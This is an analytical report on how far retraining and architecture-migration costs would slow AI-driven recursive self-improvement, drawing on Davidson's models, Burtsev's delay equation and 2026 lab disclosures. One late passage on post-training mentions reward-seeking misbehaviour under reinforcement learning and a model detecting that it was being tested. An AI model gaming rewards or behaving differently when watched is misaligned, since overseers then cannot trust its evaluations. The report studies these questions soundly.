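Davidson also built two spreadsheet models that start when AI takes over all AI research. At that point, the first AI capable of this has just finished a 100-day training run of $10^{29}$ FLOP, and algorithms are doubling in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

In the model without retraining, all the compute from that run goes into research, and every better algorithm immediately makes the AI workforce more productive. In the model with retraining, half the compute goes into research and half continues to train the AI, whose productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training, which weights each FLOP by the efficiency of the algorithm that used it. In one illustration, a FLOP spent on training after 60 days is worth four of the original ones, but total effective training has grown only from $1\times10^{29}$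 to $1.6\times10^{29}$ FLOP, because those 60 days used half the compute and the original run used all of it for 100 days.

The table shows how many months each model takes to reach infinity. Davidson did not run the third case with a 30-day first run.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Initial software doubling time, months | Without retraining | With a 100-day first run | With a 30-day first run |
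|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The formula for $T_\infty$ gives 5.2 months for three doublings, close to the 5 months in the table. By the growth argument, retraining should raise the number of doublings from three to four and lengthen the time by a third, to about 7 months. The spreadsheet gives 16 months, about three times as long as without retraining.

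Davidson attributes the disagreement between the growth argument and the spreadsheet to their different starting points. In the growth argument, laboratories shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so by the time software progress is ten times faster, a run that used to take 90 days takes nine. In the spreadsheet, research is already ten times faster but training runs are still their original length, which delays progress for months. This starting point makes sense if AI takes over research suddenly. If automation comes gradually, laboratories have time and good reason to shorten their runs beforehand.

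The division of compute probably explains part of the slowdown too. Giving only half the compute to research doubles the time for the first doubling of research effort, from about 30 days to 60. By the formula above, this alone would lengthen the explosion from about 5 months to 10, which is also the spreadsheet's result with a 30-day first run. The match is only rough evidence, because the continued training also adds compute that the other model lacks, but it suggests that shortening the first run further would not have made the two methods agree.

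Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. The spreadsheet is a rough guide at best, and the note's figures for one illustration disagree: the table shows effective training growing 13-fold in 200 days, while the text gives 100-fold.

### Whether old training carries over

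For architecture changes, the most important assumption in the spreadsheet is that new training simply adds to old training. The AI keeps the full benefit of its first 100 days and learns at the latest efficiency from then on. If the latest improvement is a new architecture, this implies that moving to it requires no repair, loses no skills and carries no penalty for having started in the old design.

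Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil made a version in which every new model starts from scratch, but reports no result from it. A simple calculation can still show how far apart the two assumptions are. Let $E_0$ be the old model's effective training and $C$ the compute spent on its successor. As in the earlier comparison of conversion with a fresh run, $g$ is the value of each unit of new training in a fresh model, $h$ is its value in a converted one, and $C_{\text{repair}}$ is the compute needed for repair. The successor's effective training is

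$$E_{\text{free}}=E_0+gC,\qquad E_{\text{converted}}=E_0+h(C-C_{\text{repair}}),\qquad E_{\text{scratch}}=gC$$

Suppose the old model trained for 100 days, one day of training with the new design is worth two with the old, and the laboratory wants a successor with the equivalent of 200 days of training on the old design. A five-day repair would be 5% of the original run, which is near the top of the range for the production conversions that included little new training.

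| How the successor gets its training | Value of a new day | Training time, days |
|---|---|---|
| Free migration | 2 | 50 |
| Conversion | 2 | 55 |
| Conversion | 1.5 | 72 |
| From scratch | 2 | 100 |
| Conversion | 1 | 105 |

Converting a model takes close to the time Davidson assumes if the converted model learns as efficiently as a fresh one. If it still learns at the old rate, conversion takes slightly longer than starting again, so the laboratory would start again. A laboratory that picks the faster option will therefore take between 50 and 100 days, depending mostly on how much the converted model learns from each new day of training, which no one has measured well.

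The time saved also depends on how much effective training increases with each generation. If the successor needs $G$ times the old model's effective training, instant migration saves a fraction $1/G$ of the training time. That is half for a doubling but only a tenth for a tenfold increase, so a laboratory that waits to improve by that much loses little by starting from scratch. Fast migration therefore helps most when laboratories make small, frequent improvements, as they would have to do to achieve very short cycles.

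All of these calculations treat capability as a single quantity that follows effective compute. Davidson and Houlden note that this could be too optimistic, since an explosion may need a lot of compute to generate good training data. It could also be too pessimistic, if researchers find architectures that gain more from each doubling of compute. Converted models pose a further problem, because a model such as Brumby can match the original's loss and still do much worse on hard tests. Self-improvement requires the converted model to keep its ability to do research, which depends heavily on long reasoning, one of the hardest skills to preserve in a conversion.

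### How delay changes the growth of an improvement

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates two questions that the other models tend to combine, namely whether improvements reinforce themselves and how quickly they do so. The first depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

$$\mathcal R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ measures how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity. The factor $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. The denominator $\sigma$ measures how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if $\mathcal R$ is above 1, while the improvements shrink with each cycle if it is below 1.

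Let $\xi$ be a small extra improvement, $v$ the current rate of progress and $\tau$ the cycle time. Burtsev derives

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt}=-v\sigma\,\xi(t)+v\sigma\mathcal R\,\xi(t-\tau)$$

The first term is the drag from harder research. The second is the benefit from AI research, which depends on the improvement as it stood one cycle ago. If $\xi$ grows like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is now a growth rate, the equation becomes

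$$\lambda+v\sigma=v\sigma\,\mathcal R\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

The factor $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ is the delay term. A longer cycle makes it smaller and slows growth, but it can't stop growth if $\mathcal R$ is above 1. Near that threshold the growth rate is approximately

$$\lambda\approx\frac{v\sigma(\mathcal R-1)}{1+v\sigma\mathcal R\tau}$$

so a process that has just become self-reinforcing may look like ordinary progress for a while. At the other extreme, when research is very fast, $\lambda$ becomes negligible beside $v\sigma$. The equation then reduces to $1=\mathcal R e^{-\lambda\tau}$, which gives

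$$\lambda\to\frac{\ln\mathcal R}{\tau}$$

The retraining objection predicts this limit. An improvement can multiply by $\mathcal R$ only once per cycle, however much research the AI workforce does. With $\mathcal R=2$, it doubles every 100 days for a 100-day cycle and every 30 days for a 30-day cycle.

The next table shows how many times larger an improvement becomes in a year, according to the full equation with $\mathcal R=2$. The first column, $v\sigma$, is the rate at which progress makes further research harder, and it rises with the speed of research.

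| $v\sigma$, per year | 100-day cycle | 30-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 65 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,900 |
| Limit for very fast research | 13 | 4,600 |

Cutting the cycle from 100 days to 30 changes the result greatly when research is fast, but makes little difference when research is slow, because the shortage of ideas then holds progress back more than the wait for a new model. The equation assumes that $\mathcal R$ and the other quantities stay constant, which they would not do during growth of this size, so the largest numbers are not forecasts. Burtsev also notes that limits on running research in parallel may constrain progress before the cycle time does.

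In this model, lost skills could matter more than lost time, because cycle time doesn't affect $\mathcal R$, but a conversion that damages research ability would lower $\chi$ and therefore $\mathcal R$. If $\mathcal R$ is 1.2 and a poor conversion destroys a fifth of the benefit that would have reached the next model, $\mathcal R$ falls to 0.96 and improvements stop reinforcing themselves. A laboratory might therefore do better with a slow migration that preserves reasoning than with a fast one that harms it.

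New architectures can also sustain the acceleration. In Burtsev's scenarios, $\sigma$ rises as researchers use up the ideas available within one paradigm, and $\mathcal R$ eventually drops below 1. A major architectural advance can open up new ideas and raise $\mathcal R$ again. Avoiding new architectures to save migration time could therefore end the acceleration earlier.

### How much faster training shortens the cycle

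The $\tau$ in this model covers much more than training. It includes finding an improvement, testing it, writing the software, training and checking the successor, and putting it to work. Burtsev uses half a year in the main scenarios. Suppose training takes 90 days of a 180-day cycle, and cheap migration cuts it to five. The other steps still take 90 days, so the cycle falls to 95:

$$\frac{90+90}{90+5}\approx1.9$$

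Training 18 times faster makes the loop only 1.9 times as fast, and even instant training would only double the loop's speed. With $\mathcal R=2$ and very fast research, an improvement would grow about 14-fold in a year instead of 4-fold.

The same cut becomes more valuable if AI speeds up everything else:

| Time for all other steps, days | Cycle with 90 days of training | Cycle with 5 days of training | Gain in speed |
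|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 180 | 95 | 1.9 times |
| 45 | 135 | 50 | 2.7 times |
| 9 | 99 | 14 | 7.1 times |

If a laboratory made every other step ten times faster but training still took 90 days, the cycle would shorten only from 180 days to 99. Fast migration therefore helps only a little while people still do much of the testing and engineering, but helps a lot once AI does that work quickly.

### Parallel training and overlapping steps

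The growth argument and the example above both require that a laboratory can train in less time when it needs less compute. That depends on where the saving comes from. Training time is the number of weight updates multiplied by the time each takes, so a run of 500,000 updates at 15.5 seconds each lasts 90 days. If a better design can learn as much from half as many tokens, it needs half as many updates and finishes in 45 days on the same chips. If it needs half the compute per token, each update has half as much work to share among the chips. They may then spend more of their time waiting for one another, so the run could take longer than 45 days. Larger batches could reduce the number of updates, but only up to the critical batch size that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Davidson warns that if training does not parallelise well enough, retraining could slow an explosion much more than the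 growth argument implies.

The growth argument also assumes that research and training happen one after the other, but laboratories continue their research while a model trains. If each takes 90 days, a laboratory that overlaps them can finish a new model every 90 days instead of every 180. The feedback loop still takes 180 days, so the cycle time in Burtsev's equation doesn't change. Model 3 benefits from research by model 1, because model 2 is still training when that research is done. Research and training also have to share the available chips. In this example, cutting training to five days would hardly change how often new models appear, since research still takes 90 days, but it would let each model contribute to its immediate successor.

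Some improvements don't require long training. A laboratory can change the software around a model within minutes, compress its weights so that it runs faster, or fine-tune it for a few days, and then use the result immediately. It can repeat these short cycles many times while a new model trains. Ord doubts that they could sustain an intelligence explosion alone, because each changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research and would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

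## How far migration costs slow self-improvement in practice

How much retraining slows the research loop depends on how long training runs last and how much a lab can improve its models between them. Outsiders had little evidence on either until November and December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that roughly separate gains made during pre-training from those made afterwards.

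### How long a training run lasts

Epoch AI estimated in July 2025, from 38 leading language models released after 2020, that training time was growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expected the growth to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because a run that started later with better methods would outperform a longer one. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

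A short calculation gives the same limit as Epoch AI's. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a rate $g$, and a laboratory wants the best possible model by date $T$. If it starts training at date $S$ and keeps that date's methods throughout, its effective training is

$$E=e^{gS}(T-S),\qquad \frac{dE}{dS}=0\ \Rightarrow\ T-S=\frac1g$$

Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips offer 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. At these rates, $g=\ln3+\ln1.35\approx1.40$ per year and the best run length is 8.6 months.

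If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about one month. Laboratories would then have good reason to shorten their runs, as Davidson assumes in the growth argument. However, the formula can't show whether they could fit enough training into a month.

The formula also assumes that a laboratory can't change its methods in the middle of a run. If conversion took little compute, a laboratory could do so for any design that can reuse the old weights. It could keep training one model and update its architecture along the way, as OpenAI did for ten months with its Dota 2 agent, rather than hold those improvements for the next run.

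Some current runs may be much shorter than nine months. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Anthropic's disclosures. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues achieved, 100,000 H100 chips would perform that much computation in about a month. This cluster size is illustrative, since Anthropic has not said how many chips it used or for how long. The largest models may also have used more computation, because the claim covers only "most" models, as a reply to backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

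### What changed between the releases of 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the equivalent figures for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model's abilities improve while its loss stays the same, the gain probably came from later training.

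OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show this. The capability score here is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5 between June 2024 and February 2025. The equal losses show that Anthropic didn't need a better base model to get these gains, though they don't prove that it reused the same one.

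Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. That measure allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on.

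Base models also started to improve quickly in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Growth in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. The next table gives Anthropic's figures, as reported by 机器之心. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different scales.

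| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic released a stronger model every month or two. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same loss. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a much lower loss. Post-training presumably changed in both steps, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the second gain came from the new base model.

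The unreleased models matter more for self-improvement, because a laboratory can use a model for research long before selling it. Anthropic was already using its November model, its strongest, inside the company. Its three unreleased models each had a clearly lower loss than the one before, and all three appeared within about three months. If each took three months to pre-train, the runs must have overlapped. Otherwise, the runs were shorter, or Anthropic made some of the models by converting earlier ones or training them further. The published figures fit all of these explanations, so they don't show whether Anthropic migrated any learned skills.

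### Two ways round a long training run

Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would limit an intelligence explosion. They consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most important of these steps. They suggest that a laboratory could work around long training runs by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training, but say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

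Their own estimate of the speed of an explosion shows how much the workarounds would have to achieve. It starts with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. After AI takes over all AI research, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. The estimate assumes every improvement helps the AI workforce immediately.

The third doubling in efficiency begins after about eight months and takes 2.6 months, less time than a three-month training run. The ninth takes 15 days. If runs still lasted three months then, efficiency would double about six times during each one, and a new model would finish training with methods 64 times less efficient than the latest. The laboratory could use part of that gain to shorten the run.

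How much post-training can do alone depends on the base model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think post-training could plausibly turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, self-improvement could speed up a great deal before any laboratory had to migrate to a new architecture. They also say it is unclear how much further post-training can go without better base models. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept training better base models in 2026, so they evidently still consider them worth the cost.

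Relying on post-training may also make models less safe. Kaplan argues that limiting only pre-training would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores or misbehave in other ways. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is preliminary, partly because the largest model was the best at detecting that it was being tested.

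Research done while a better base model is delayed can still be used later. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a limit on pre-training, unused algorithmic improvements would pile up and could cause a sudden jump once the limit ended. Slow retraining would similarly lead to fewer, larger jumps. The AI workforce would still be less capable during the delay, because it would have to do its research with the old model.

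### How fast research is speeding up

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

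The estimate is based largely on the capability index. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of METR's assessment. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

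Anthropic's current migration costs, whatever they are, did not prevent this acceleration. The assessment can't show how much faster the company would have moved without them, and the difference might be very small for a laboratory that improves its models mainly through post-training.

In Anthropic's account, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so the compute used in a training run has become a poor guide to the model's capabilities. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP in a single run. Each run would then finish sooner as the developer acquired more chips, provided the extra chips could share the work efficiently. Shorter runs would reduce the need to convert old models.

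Architecture is only one part of that algorithmic progress. A low figure for the final run also doesn't mean that research needs little compute. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Whether something else limits progress first

Compute for experiments may hold research back more than training time does. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether additional research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Its answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily laboratories replace one with the other as relative prices change. Abundant AI labour can largely make up for scarce compute if $\sigma$ is above 1, but research stalls without more compute if it is below 1.

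Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted research compute directly. It was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a laboratory could run. The data are not enough to determine which version is right. For every company and year, they assumed one unit of research compute for every three of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that a change in that ratio could badly distort the second estimate.

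If the pessimistic version is correct, low-compute conversion would let a laboratory test more designs, a benefit that models of training time leave out. Under the 1:3 ratio, the laboratory's research budget covers only a third of one full training run. If it can test a new attention layer by converting an existing model with 5% of the compute of a full run, the same budget covers six such tests at full size. These tests would show whether the design works in a converted model, but not how efficiently a model with that design would learn from scratch.

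Another limit is the strength of the feedback itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition for acceleration that continues without more people or compute:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ is the rate at which it improves, and $C$ is AI capability. Each $\varepsilon$ is the percentage change in the first quantity for a 1% rise in the second. The first term measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. The product combines the effect of better algorithms on AI capability with the effect of that capability on the speed of research.

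Cunningham and colleagues find from existing data that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point currently makes it 9% more productive. At that rate, a model that scores five points higher would make research about 1.5 times as productive, compared with the roughly 2 times required.

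This is a strong reason to doubt that migration is holding self-improvement back now. Training time isn't part of the condition, so instant migration would not turn weak feedback into an explosion. The doubling METR found at Anthropic is consistent with this, because a laboratory can speed up while its staff and compute are also growing. But Cunningham's group also finds that the effect has been getting stronger, and if it passes the threshold, training time will matter much more.

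The feedback is still weak partly because of the quality of AI's research work. Cunningham's group mentions that AI may lack the "taste" to choose good research directions. Chan and colleagues collected mixed evidence. In some situations AI systems predict better than people which research ideas will succeed, but GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People were still closely involved in most of the work, which limits the extent to which faster training can shorten the cycle.

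A shortage of data may come to limit new base models more than conversions. According to Chan's group, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. A conversion needs far less text and can reuse the old model's training data. AI research also has an advantage over fields such as biology, because models can test their own code changes and learn from the results.

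Safety work can already take longer than a conversion. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In the expensive case of the earlier estimate, a conversion and everything that went with it occupied the cluster for 11.6 days. Amodei has also suggested waiting some days between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. Both delays would directly lengthen the research loop, but testing a model before public release would not if the company were already using it internally.

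### How long each kind of improvement has to wait

The table ranks improvements by how long migration or retraining delays their use by the AI workforce. It excludes the time needed to invent each improvement.

| Type of improvement | Delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | Minutes to hours, with no migration | High |
| Post-training | Days to several weeks, with no change of architecture | High for the delay, low for how far the gains can go |
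| A component that fits into the old model, such as new attention | About 1 to 12 days of computing, or one to four months including engineering | Moderate for the computing, low for the total |
| A wholly new design, trained from scratch | Three months or more of pre-training, then post-training | Moderate today, low for a period of rapid self-improvement |

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* why the fast improvements can't replace the slow ones indefinitely. Pre-training gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the surrounding tools let it apply the knowledge to a task.

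The estimate for a convertible component is the least certain, because its one-to-four-month range includes guesses about engineering time and no company has published a dated account of a conversion from first idea to internal use. AI that writes software well could shorten the engineering considerably. The ability lost in conversion may matter as much as the delay. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, or about 3.5 a month. At that pace, a conversion that loses one point sets progress back about nine days. A conversion that saves a month of training is therefore worthwhile only if it loses fewer than 3.5 points, and a serious loss in long reasoning could still go unnoticed in an average score.

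A completely new design may also have to wait for a training run to begin. If each run takes three months and the next starts as soon as the last one ends, an improvement found at a random moment waits six weeks on average for the next run. Including the run itself, the average delay before post-training is four and a half months. With three times as many chips, the laboratory could start a run every month and cut the average delay to three and a half months. Using those chips to shorten each run to one month instead would cut it to six weeks, but only if training can be spread efficiently over that many chips.
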